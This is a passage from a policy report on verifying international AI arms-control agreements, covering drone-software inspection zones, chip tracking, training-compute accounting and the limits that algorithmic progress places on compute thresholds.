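where *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, *τ* the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded, *S* the reward for complying, *G* the gain from success and *k* the cost of trying. The right side is what a cheat can expect to gain. The left side is what it can expect to lose, since the reward stops if monitors catch the attempt and also if the attempt succeeds, because the model assumes that everyone then finds out.

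Suppose country B has promised country A not to put banned targeting software in its drones. A secret attempt would have a 20 per cent chance of success, bring B a gain of 90 if it succeeded, and cost 2, so B can expect to gain 0.2 × 90 − 2 = 16 by cheating. The reward for complying is 20, so the expected loss is 4 + 16*τ*. B will therefore comply only if A has at least a 75 per cent chance of catching it.

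The deal is worth 30 to A. Attacking B would be worth only 10 if A had learned nothing from inspections, but more if its inspectors had seen a lot. The increase depends on what else they see. Suppose that attacking is worth 10 + 40*τ* if B uses the same software throughout its armed forces, and 10 + 16*τ* if the drones have their own software.

| Chance of catching B | B's expected loss from cheating (expected gain: 16) | Value to A of attacking, shared software (value of deal: 30) | Value to A of attacking, separate software (value of deal: 30) |
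|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| 50% | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| 75% | 16 | 40 | 22 |
| 100% | 20 | 50 | 26 |

With shared software, B is safe from A only if inspections have at most a 50 per cent chance of catching B cheating, but deterring B from cheating takes at least a 75 per cent chance. No level of inspection meets both conditions, so the countries make no deal, even though both would gain from one. With separate software, any chance of 75 per cent or more works.

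The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing except whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however quickly B could arm and however slowly A could respond. B would arm anyway without a deal, so A loses nothing by agreeing to one that would let it learn of any cheating at once. Nitze's standard is stricter, since it rules out a treaty that a state could break with a two-hour software update. Coe and Vaynman's result seems to depend on A keeping up its defences while the deal lasts. If A relaxed them, a sudden violation would leave it worse off than it would be without a deal, and Nitze's standard would be the safer guide.

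### What makes the trade-off severe

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when the controlled item resembles something civilian or when inspectors would see other secrets beside it, as in Vaynman and Volpe's later theory. They also expect it to be worse when the item is small, quick to produce or made at many sites, and when the site is military or the country is generally closed. For example, inspectors can check a ban on producing fissile material by visiting a few large plants. To check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they might have to visit many military bases, because the work is small in scale and easy to pass off as tests of conventional explosives.

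AI inside weapons resembles bomb-making in almost every respect, so it is hard to inspect. Training a large model in a civilian data centre is more like producing fissile material, although a company may keep valuable commercial secrets in the same building.

Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three historical cases, including Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. A government that keeps inspectors away from its AI might likewise be complying without its rivals being able to tell.

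Between the world wars, Britain opposed general inspections of its forces because they would expose weaknesses. France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without permission. In the Cold War, the first round of talks on medium-range missiles failed when the two sides thought the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets was severe. The second round produced the INF Treaty, which included inspections, after they had come to see the trade-off as mild.

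The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the stakes were high. But that figure does not measure the share of failed negotiations that the trade-off explains, and Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves. The cases are therefore better evidence that the trade-off can prevent a deal than of how often it does.

### How new monitoring tools change the trade-off

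Better instruments should make treaties easier to verify, but they may also make spying easier. Vaynman examined this problem in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* and identified three ways a new tool can matter.

Some tools, such as cheap small satellites, let a state see more from outside its rival's borders. These satellites make agreements more likely because the state would be observing its rival with or without a treaty. They are good for finding buildings and vehicles but can't read a network's weights.

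A tool can also change how well the two sides can control, and prove, what monitors collect. Vaynman calls this demonstrable control. A host can decide where human inspectors go and how long they stay, but it cannot stop them from looking around or check what they remember. With a camera, it can fix the direction and resolution. Hosts have reason to be suspicious, because American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component. Physicists have tried to solve this problem for nuclear warheads with zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm that two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics. Other researchers hope to check training runs confidentially in a similar way.

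The third effect is on concealment. A host that can hide everything irrelevant to the treaty will accept inspections more readily, but the same ability helps it hide violations. Vaynman suspects that most innovations help with both.

She assessed AI as a tool for monitoring other weapons and concluded that it makes agreements less likely. A country hosting inspectors used to know roughly what it had to hide, but it cannot know what a rival's AI might infer from a few harmless-looking details. The rival could reassure the host only by revealing how its own AI works. Interpretability tools would also reveal too much if inspectors used them on military models, since a tool that shows what a network does could also help a rival copy or fool it.

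Showing that inspectors can collect only what was agreed may not be enough either. The Open Skies Treaty allowed members to fly over one another's territory with agreed sensors along routes that everyone could observe. The United States still left in 2020, after a debate in which critics claimed that Russia was learning about American infrastructure from its flights.

### Opening only the part that fires

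Mittelsteadt proposes to solve both problems by showing inspectors very little. If a treaty forbade a drone to fire without a person's order, for example, the two sides would agree to open only the subsystem that releases its weapons, which Mittelsteadt calls a verification zone. The rest, including the operating system, would stay closed as a quarantine zone. Inspectors would presume that the closed part contains AI, so the owner would have nothing to prove about it and no reason to show it.

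The inspector first checks that the weapons-release subsystem contains no AI, then traces every connection through which it can receive an order to fire. The drone fails if an order can come from the closed part, because an AI might have sent it. It passes if orders can come only from another open part that contains no AI and takes its instructions from a person. The inspector never has to understand a neural network and learns nothing about how the drone flies or recognises targets. In the invented case above, this inspection would move country B from shared software towards separate software, where a deal is possible.

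When a drone passes the test, the inspector knows that no AI in the closed part could fire its weapons at that moment. The test does not show how the pilot decides whether to fire. Mittelsteadt would allow a "centaur checkpoint", through which a navigation AI could send target coordinates but not the order to fire, so a drone could pass even if its pilot approved whatever the AI proposed. The pilot also usually sends the order by radio from somewhere else. A program at the ground station could send the same signal, so inspectors would have to trace the order there too.

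A drone could fail the inspection even if it contains no AI. In an ordinary drone, the operating system coordinates the other parts and may pass the pilot's order to the weapon. Because the operating system is in the closed part, the inspector has to assume that an AI could have given the order. Most existing drones would probably fail for this reason.

States would therefore have to redesign their drones. Engineers could give the weapon its own connection to the pilot, with no wire between the weapon and the closed part. Or they could send all orders through a checkpoint, a short program that accepts orders only from approved sources and is simple enough for an inspector to read. Mittelsteadt warns that a checkpoint may slow the drone down, and that opening part of the system may help hackers. He also expects some subsystems in current designs to be too interconnected to separate, so states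 would have to introduce the changes gradually as they replace their weapons, which could take decades. When he wrote in 2021, the United States was still carrying out changes required by the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it had joined in 1997.

Mittelsteadt did not try the scheme on a real drone. He left engineers to find out whether they can separate the zones, how much this would reduce performance and security, and what an inspector might learn by accident. As the Russian drones showed, the scheme is also no use for weapons that crash into their targets. Still, the scheme weakens the argument from opacity, because inspectors don't have to understand a network if the treaty limits what the network is connected to rather than what it can do or decide.

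### Whether the obstacle is technical or political

Scharre and Lamberth see two ways around the trade-off. Engineers might learn to verify how software behaves without exposing private information, or states might decide that the benefits of inspection are worth the exposure, as they have for some other weapons.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be seriously open to a deal before anyone can work out how to enforce it, and that they do not seem to be at present. Coe and Vaynman argue instead that domestic politics obstructs arms control because the trade-off is usually severe, with hawks on one side demanding more intrusive monitoring than the other side can safely allow.

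The INF Treaty fits both accounts, because between the two rounds of talks the two sides' view of the trade-off changed and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary of her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

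In 2026, AI companies promised to give outsiders more access. The news agency ANI reported in September that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

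These promises suggest that companies can tolerate close scrutiny of their most valuable models, which weakens the claim that commercial secrecy rules out inspection. They do not show whether inspections could meet the security requirement, because the evaluators and auditors would not be working for a military rival such as China.

The US-China dialogue on AI does involve two rivals. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry said in September that the two countries had held their first talks on AI as part of wider trade negotiations. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to share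 methods for testing advanced models before release. Two days before the leaders met again in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or which incidents would count.

Neither step lets one government examine the other's systems. The channel relies on each state to report its own incidents, and a state can use a rival's testing methods only on models it already has. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. Such exchanges would avoid the trade-off but do little to show whether either side was keeping a promise about its weapons.

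Trump and Xi made such a promise when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, if Bessent's account is right. He said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons. Rediff also quotes a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control. On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

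Mittelsteadt designed his inspections to check rules like a promise to keep humans involved. To check such a promise his way, the United States and China would have to rebuild their drones and then let each other inspect the weapons-release subsystems. Neither government appears to have proposed this, so it is too early to say whether either would refuse.

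## Verifying AI development by tracking chips

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. A state can copy the trained model in minutes but not the chips, and the time a chip spends on one job is unavailable for any other. Since 2023, researchers have used these facts to design ways of verifying limits on AI development. Under these designs, inspectors would establish how many AI chips a country has and ask the owners to account for how they have used them, rather than search for forbidden software.

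The July 2023 CyberScoop article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* explains the focus on chips using the "AI triad", a term the researcher Ben Buchanan popularised for the ingredients of modern AI: data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, so their spread is nearly impossible to control. The most powerful chips, however, are physical goods from a handful of companies, and Nvidia dominates the top of the market. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, admitted that he could imagine better forms of governance than controlling hardware, but called it "the best one we have available".

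### The idea before 2023

The idea is older than the detailed proposals. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Tim Hwang wrote about how computing power could shape AI's effects on society. In October 2022, Scharre and Lamberth listed limits on compute as one of four ways to deal with the verification problem, alongside intrusive inspections, limits on a weapon's visible features and rules about its behaviour. They wrote that states could restrict either specialised AI chips, which would work only if the banned capability needed those chips, or large-scale compute of any kind.

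Scharre and Lamberth were unsure how long tracking chips would work. Leading laboratories were spending heavily on large training runs, but they did not know whether the results justified the cost or how long the trend could last.

They were more confident that governments could influence who gets advanced chips. In 2020, the United States restricted the use of American chipmaking equipment, which cut off the Chinese company Huawei from 5G chips made in Taiwan. But they warned that a country that loses access to a vital technology will try harder to make its own.

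The same month, the US government banned the export to China of high-end AI chips and the equipment for making the most advanced chips. CyberScoop called this a preview of what an international regime might look like, and reported that the US had won support from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Export controls only partly resemble such a regime, because they deny chips to a country without checking how anyone uses them.

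Shavit (2023) published the first detailed design for such checks in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. He noted that American officials had justified the export ban partly by the fear that China would use the chips to develop weapons or abuse human rights. The officials could not tell harmful training from harmless training, so they blocked both. Shavit argued that if Chinese companies could prove what they used the chips for, the two governments might be able to lift some of the restrictions.

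China would then gain something from accepting inspections. Paul Scharre suggested a similar bargain to CyberScoop, in which states that joined a control regime would get easier access to powerful models for peaceful use. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, was less sure. He said most states value the IAEA because it helps them with things like radiotherapy and power plants, and he saw no clear sign that an agency was needed to spread AI's benefits.

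### The scale of a large training run

Suppose that a treaty forbids training runs of 10^26 FLOP. A modern AI chip might sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of the peak speed that Shavit uses for Nvidia's H100. In 100 days, one chip would do

*4 × 10^14 × 86,400 × 100 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP*,

so the run would need about 29,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, they need about 40 megawatts. At $30,000 per H100, a price that Baker and colleagues cite, the chips alone would cost about $870 million.

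A state could use fewer chips for longer, or more chips for a shorter time.

| Length of the run | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 135 megawatts |
| 100 days | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 1 year | 7,900 | 11 megawatts |

A slow training run is easier to hide but gives inspectors more time to find it. Even a slow run takes far more power than using a model. The 25 chips that hold one copy of a trillion-parameter model would draw only 35 kilowatts.

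Training compute has kept growing, though Scharre and Lamberth doubted it would. GPT-3 (2020) took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful models at the time at about 10^25 FLOP, roughly thirty times as much.

By early 2025, according to Baker and colleagues, leading AI development was approaching the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips. A data centre with 200,000 of the chips in this example would draw 280 megawatts, seven times what the forbidden run needs. This growth has made the largest data centres easier to find, but a state could now carry out the whole forbidden run in a small part of a known data centre, so inspectors would need to know what is happening inside.

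### How Shavit's scheme works

Shavit assumed that a chip owner would cheat only if it could still appear to comply. His scheme therefore has to make a forbidden training run leave evidence that the owner cannot remove or explain away.

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide its weights among many chips. Shavit wanted each chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, to pause the chip at random moments and copy the fragment of the model stored there. The owner keeps the copy, and the chip records only a cryptographic hash of it, the kind of fingerprint that Mittelsteadt proposed for drone software. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could briefly replace the real weights with innocuous ones.

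When inspectors find a hash, they ask the owner which training run produced it. The owner must supply a record of the run, which Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the training settings, the data in the order the developer used it, and copies of the full weights saved at intervals. The millions or billions of numbers in a fragment depend on the whole history of the run, so it should be very hard to invent a different history that ends in the same fragment.

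The inspectors then test whether the record is true. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so they repeat a few short segments. They start from a saved set of weights, *W_i*, train for *k* steps on the recorded data, and compare their result, *W′*, with the weights the owner saved at that point. They accept the segment if

*‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε*,

which means that the two sets of weights differ by less than a small amount, *ε*. Some difference is normal because chips do not repeat long calculations exactly. Repeating 1 per cent of the run in the example above would take 290 chips for 100 days.

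Inspectors would do this work on a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The owner would bring in the record, and the inspectors would learn only whether it had passed. They could then use the same cluster to check whether the run obeyed the treaty, for example by adding up its compute, searching the training data for forbidden material or testing the finished model's abilities.

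A cheat could present one long run as several short ones, each below the limit. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can regenerate from a short code. A cheat could also start with a snapshot and construct a false training record to match it. This would be harder if the owner had to log a hash of its data and settings before training begins, when nobody knows what the snapshots will contain. That remedy does not obviously work for some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because the training data does not exist in advance. Developers of leading models now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so this gap has become more important since 2023.

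Other researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the segment test, and Shavit left a provably secure version to future work. But he thought inspectors had one advantage, because an owner has to submit its record without knowing every test they will run. The IAEA similarly keeps some of its methods secret.

### Counting chips from the factory onwards

The snapshots are useful only if inspectors know which chips exist. Shavit therefore proposed a directory of every AI chip and its owner, which an international group of governments would start compiling at the factories.

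In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could produce chips at the 14-nanometre level or below, which efficient AI training requires. The most advanced factories depend on lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and Wasil and colleagues note that these machines come from one company, ASML. Inspectors could count a factory's machines and measure its floor to estimate the largest number of chips it could have made, then compare that estimate with the declared number.

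After production, other companies cut the silicon wafers into chips and package them, often at more dispersed sites. Monitors would follow the wafers and chips through each step to the first owner, and whoever last held a missing batch would have to explain the loss. Later owners would report sales and damage. Inspectors could then check the total each year, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. The number of chips in the directory at the start of the year, plus those made and minus those destroyed, should exactly equal the number at the end, because chips can be counted individually, like intact fuel assemblies.

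Data-centre operators buy most AI chips and already keep track of expensive equipment, so Shavit thought they could handle the extra work. He would exempt individuals who buy only a few chips. Chips sold before monitoring began are harder to trace, and many lack the security features his scheme needs.

### How many chips inspectors must check

The inspectors would not have to examine every chip in the directory. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips holds evidence of a violation, and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one is

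*1 − (1 − f)^n*.

If 1 per cent of the chips hold evidence, checking 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. The IAEA's sampling formula gives almost the same number for a large stock of chips.

The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of chips that hold evidence, so the same training run takes more checks to find in a larger stock. The table assumes that all 29,000 chips in the example run hold evidence.

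| Declared chips | Fraction used in the forbidden run | Checks for a 95% chance of finding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29% | 9 |
| 1 million | 2.9% | 102 |
| 10 million | 0.29% | about 1,030 |

A government could also spread a training run over several companies so that each contributes only a few of its chips. Inspectors would then have to sample all the companies' chips as if they had a single owner.

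To check a chip, an inspector would confirm its serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering. The inspector could do this at the data centre, or the owner could remove the storage drives and send the server to a neutral site, which may suit owners who do not want foreigners in the building.

Shavit estimated how many inspectors the world would need to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. He assumed that there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that each took a snapshot every ten days on average. At that rate, about 95 per cent of the chips in a 30-day run would record at least one snapshot. Inspectors would need to make about 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that is 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

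The stock of chips may have passed 10 million since then. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. But the largest training runs have also grown, and in Shavit's example, finding a run of 10^26 FLOP would take only about a tenth as many checks.

Finding a run within 30 days after it ends is too late by Nitze's standard, because the state already has a model it can copy. Shavit proposes setting the detection threshold at a lower level of compute and checking chips continuously. Suppose the treaty's limit is 10^25 FLOP and a state with a million declared chips begins the 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. The run passes the limit on day 10. By day 40, about 95 per cent of the chips in the run will have recorded a snapshot from the forbidden part, and 107 checks will have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If analysis takes 10 days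 and other states need 30 days to respond, they can stop the run on day 80.

The state would still have a partly trained model at four times the limit on day 40 and eight times on day 80, so negotiators would have to set the limit well below the level they fear.

These numbers apply only to declared chips. If the state trains its model in a hidden building, *f* is zero, and inspectors could check every chip in the directory without finding any evidence.

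### Moving the checks off the chip

Shavit's snapshots come from a device that the party suspected of cheating owns and can take apart in private. He accepted that an attacker with unlimited access can defeat a chip's protections, so he relied on later inspections to find the physical damage.

Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about chips that monitor themselves. They point out that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its and AMD's related technologies for 2024. A state may also design or manufacture the chips that its rival wants to rely on. If inspectors found a flaw in the hardware itself, they might be unable to fix it without replacing the chips, which would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s.

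They therefore propose separate devices that both sides examine in advance. A network tap would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the work the owner declared. Other sensors would measure the chips' power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. The owner and the inspectors could both take random devices apart to check that nobody had added a spying function or disabled a sensor.

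Power measurements would let inspectors account for chip time much as they account for plutonium. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and draws 140 megawatts. If the declared jobs explain only 100 megawatts, the other 40 could power the forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP. As with plutonium, measurement errors limit what inspectors can detect. If their estimate could be wrong by 5 per cent (an invented figure), the owner could hide 7 megawatts, enough to run 5,000 chips. Those chips could do 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, so inspectors could verify a limit of 10^26 FLOP in this data centre but not one of 10^25.

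An owner could also run declared jobs efficiently, claim they were slow, and use the time saved for something else. To detect this, inspectors need to know how fast each job should run on the owner's equipment. Baker and colleagues list this among the problems researchers still have to solve.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these devices with older methods in six "layers", based on published research and 18 expert interviews. They designed each layer so that it could in principle verify a treaty by itself.

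| Layer | What it would do | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Keep a signed record of each chip's work | Some features exist, but they are probably too insecure |
| Network taps | Sample the data that passes between chips | Needs research; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Physical sensors | Reveal chip use that declared jobs do not explain | Needs research, sensors and trusted clusters |
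| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations in confidence | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Reveal contradictions between accounts | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence without the other state's help | States already do this; effectiveness unclear |

Whatever the layers, a verifier has to establish four things:

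- the declared jobs ran as the owner described them
- those jobs obeyed the treaty
- the known data centres did no other large jobs
- the state has no hidden data centres large enough to matter

A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these methods inspectors are least likely to detect. If they would detect a false declaration with 95 per cent probability but a hidden data centre with only 40 per cent, the state will build the hidden data centre, and the treaty's real detection rate is 40 per cent. Better sensors in declared data centres would not raise that rate.

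Several layers can help if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each had an independent 40 per cent chance of detecting the hidden data centre, the chance of at least one detecting it would be 78 per cent. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent". The three that depend on people may be less independent, because a small and loyal team that keeps quiet in interviews will probably not produce whistleblowers either. But a state that wants to tamper with chips or sensors needs engineers to do it, and any of them could talk.

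### What is ready and what is not

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by the cooperation they require. States can use five of them on their own: satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Governments have long experience with most of these, though researchers still need better ways to estimate FLOP from a data centre's energy use. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the host's consent. The other two methods, location tracking and automatic reports of forbidden use, need agreed rules for making chips. Wasil and colleagues expect that states could introduce some hardware methods quickly, but that others may take several years of research.

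These groups overlap. Wasil and colleagues think an inspector in a data centre will probably need chips with activity logs to detect a forbidden training run. Inspectors could begin counting chips as soon as governments let them in, but reliable checks on what the chips have done depend on the slower hardware research. Scher and Thiergart estimate a similar wait, of one to five years, before model weights can be kept inside closely monitored data centres.

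Baker and colleagues want researchers to build and test the devices, then leading security experts to attack them, before companies manufacture them in large numbers. Precise measurements might need a sensor for every chip, which could mean making millions of sensors. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less exact.

The research has had little funding. Baker and colleagues report grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for tamper-proof devices that would enforce rules on chips, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware work after an announcement in 2025. Even at the top of that range, the total is less than 2 per cent of the cost of the chips for the example training run. They found that most of the problems on their list were getting little or no attention in early 2025. Ordinary computer security usually relies on trusting someone, such as the chip designer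 or the cloud company, but treaty verification has to work even if a government has ordered all of them to cheat.

Companies and governments have tried some of the parts. Nvidia and other chip designers have introduced or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without revealing it to each other. The UK AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. The pilot showed that an evaluator can test a model without taking possession of it. But all the participants wanted the pilot to succeed, so it provides little evidence that the technology would withstand a hostile intelligence service. Developers have also published a limited tool that produces signed certificates of how a model was trained.

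Nvidia has also sold graphics chips that detect and limit mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Wasil and colleagues treat this as the closest precedent for a chip that reports forbidden training. The precedent is discouraging in some ways, because Nvidia had to reinstate the limit on one model in 2021 after one of its own drivers removed it.

### Checking where chips are

Checking a chip's location requires less of the chip than recording its work. Wasil and colleagues describe a system in which every chip above a certain performance level has a unique identifier and a secure way to report its location.

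One way to check a chip's location is to time a message to it and back. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Delaying the answer can only make the chip seem further away than it is.

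This check proves where the secret key is, which may not be where the chip is. A state that extracted the key could leave it in a small device near the server and move the chip elsewhere. The check therefore has the same weakness as Shavit's snapshots, and inspectors would still need to examine some chips in person. A chip that stops answering may have failed, so one missing response doesn't prove cheating. But if thousands of chips stopped answering at the same time, inspectors would know which owner to visit.

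Location checks would mainly protect the directory against smuggling and secret resale. They don't show what a chip computes, so a state could run forbidden training on chips at their declared locations.

### Which objections this answers

The claim that AI leaves no detectable signature is false for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which requires tens of thousands of chips and tens of megawatts of power. The chips come from a small number of factories. Software changes after an inspection are also a much smaller problem, because a log of snapshots covers the months between visits. If the log is secure, an owner who loads different software after the inspectors leave will create evidence for them to find next time.

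Chip tracking cannot find copies of existing models, so copying is still a problem for a ban on possessing them. Copying matters much less for a limit on new development, because inspectors account for chip time instead of files.

Under a compute limit, inspectors don't need to judge a developer's purpose, but they do need to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing on the same chips, such as climate modelling. Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to do this, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt until researchers found one. Distinguishing these uses should be easier than judging purpose, because a chip's memory can help show what the chip calculated.

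The designs' answer to the secrecy objection is their most promising and their least proven. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that a deal is possible if inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, and a trusted cluster comes close to doing that. If it released 1,000 yes-or-no answers, inspectors would learn 1,000 bits about a trillion-parameter model that contains 16 trillion bits. States would also have to reveal where their large data centres are, which could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases.

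Inspectors can avoid the difficulty of understanding a neural network only if the treaty limits compute, because they can add up a run's FLOP without knowing what the model has learned. If the treaty instead forbids models that can help someone build a biological weapon, inspectors have to test for that ability. Running the tests on a trusted cluster would protect the owner's secrets but wouldn't make the tests more reliable.

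## What chip-based verification cannot show

Inspectors could account for every declared chip and still not know what models trained on those chips can do or whether the country has others. Researchers who favour compute limits have written some of the most detailed accounts of these gaps. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. He considers progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse.

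### The same ability from fewer chips

A limit on training compute works only while dangerous models need more compute than it allows. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a run that takes *N* chips today will take

*N / r^t*

chips after *t* years. The example run of 10^26 FLOP took 29,000 chips for 100 days. If *r* is 3, a developer could match the result three years later with about 1,070 chips in the same time. If *r* is 6, about 134 would do.

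Nobody knows *r* with any precision. In 2024, Ho and other researchers put it at about 3 for the years 2012 to 2023, counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. More recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

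*C = k log F + b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* its training compute, *k* a measure of how much extra compute helps, and *b* the quality of the methods and data. When *b* rises by *Δb* in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of *exp(Δb/k)*. They estimated *Δb* at 0.297 and *k* at 0.168, so the factor is about 6.

The result depends heavily on *k*, which Ho and colleagues could measure on only three generations of Meta's Llama models. The estimate is a fall of about fourfold a year for Llama 2 and twentyfold for Llama 3.1. Their full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

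The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper measures how quickly compute requirements fall for developers matching a level of ability that others have already reached. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. Compute fell sixteenfold a year on the median line and about sixtyfold a year in a weighted average.

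The lines differ widely, however. At two neighbouring levels of the index, the yearly fall was 30,000-fold at one and twofold at the other. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. The author removed both and got 16-fold and 44-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable. The critic also suspected that developers had prepared newer models specifically for the benchmarks, but agreed that threefold was too low and forecast a fall of about thirteenfold over the next year for one level of ability. The author's overall guess was twentyfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure was between twofold and 200-fold.

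Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and estimates a rate of about tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold. The table applies these rates to the example run.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9,700 | 3,200 | 1,070 |
| 6× | 4,800 | 810 | 134 |
| 10× | 2,900 | 290 | 29 |
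| 20× | 1,450 | 73 | 4 |

The bottom row extrapolates too far, because four chips cannot hold a trillion-parameter model. A treaty might also slow the fall. Epoch AI attributes much of the gain to better data, including data that stronger models produce for weaker ones. In an early example of such teaching, called distillation, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. If a treaty stopped developers from training stronger models, they would be limited to the teachers that already exist.

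Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones. One study that Epoch AI discusses compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A small secret run would therefore miss part of the benefit. But the comparison stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the compute in the example run, so it is weak evidence about training on that scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* also reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

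### Lower limits and restricted research

As training becomes more efficient, a limit on training compute becomes less useful, because a state could obey it and still train the model its rivals fear. Governments could respond by lowering the limit. Efficiency gains do not make the limit harder to verify at declared sites, because inspectors can monitor every chip there, however few a training run needs.

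*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that name the amount of training compute they would forbid. The figures range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. The lowest comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which would also monitor training from 10^22 FLOP upwards. States would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains.

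Sixteen H100s cost about $480,000 at the price used earlier, which a university department or a medium-sized company might well spend. At the speed assumed for the example run, they would need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But after three years of sixfold annual progress, the same 16 chips could match today's 10^24-FLOP model in just over eight days.

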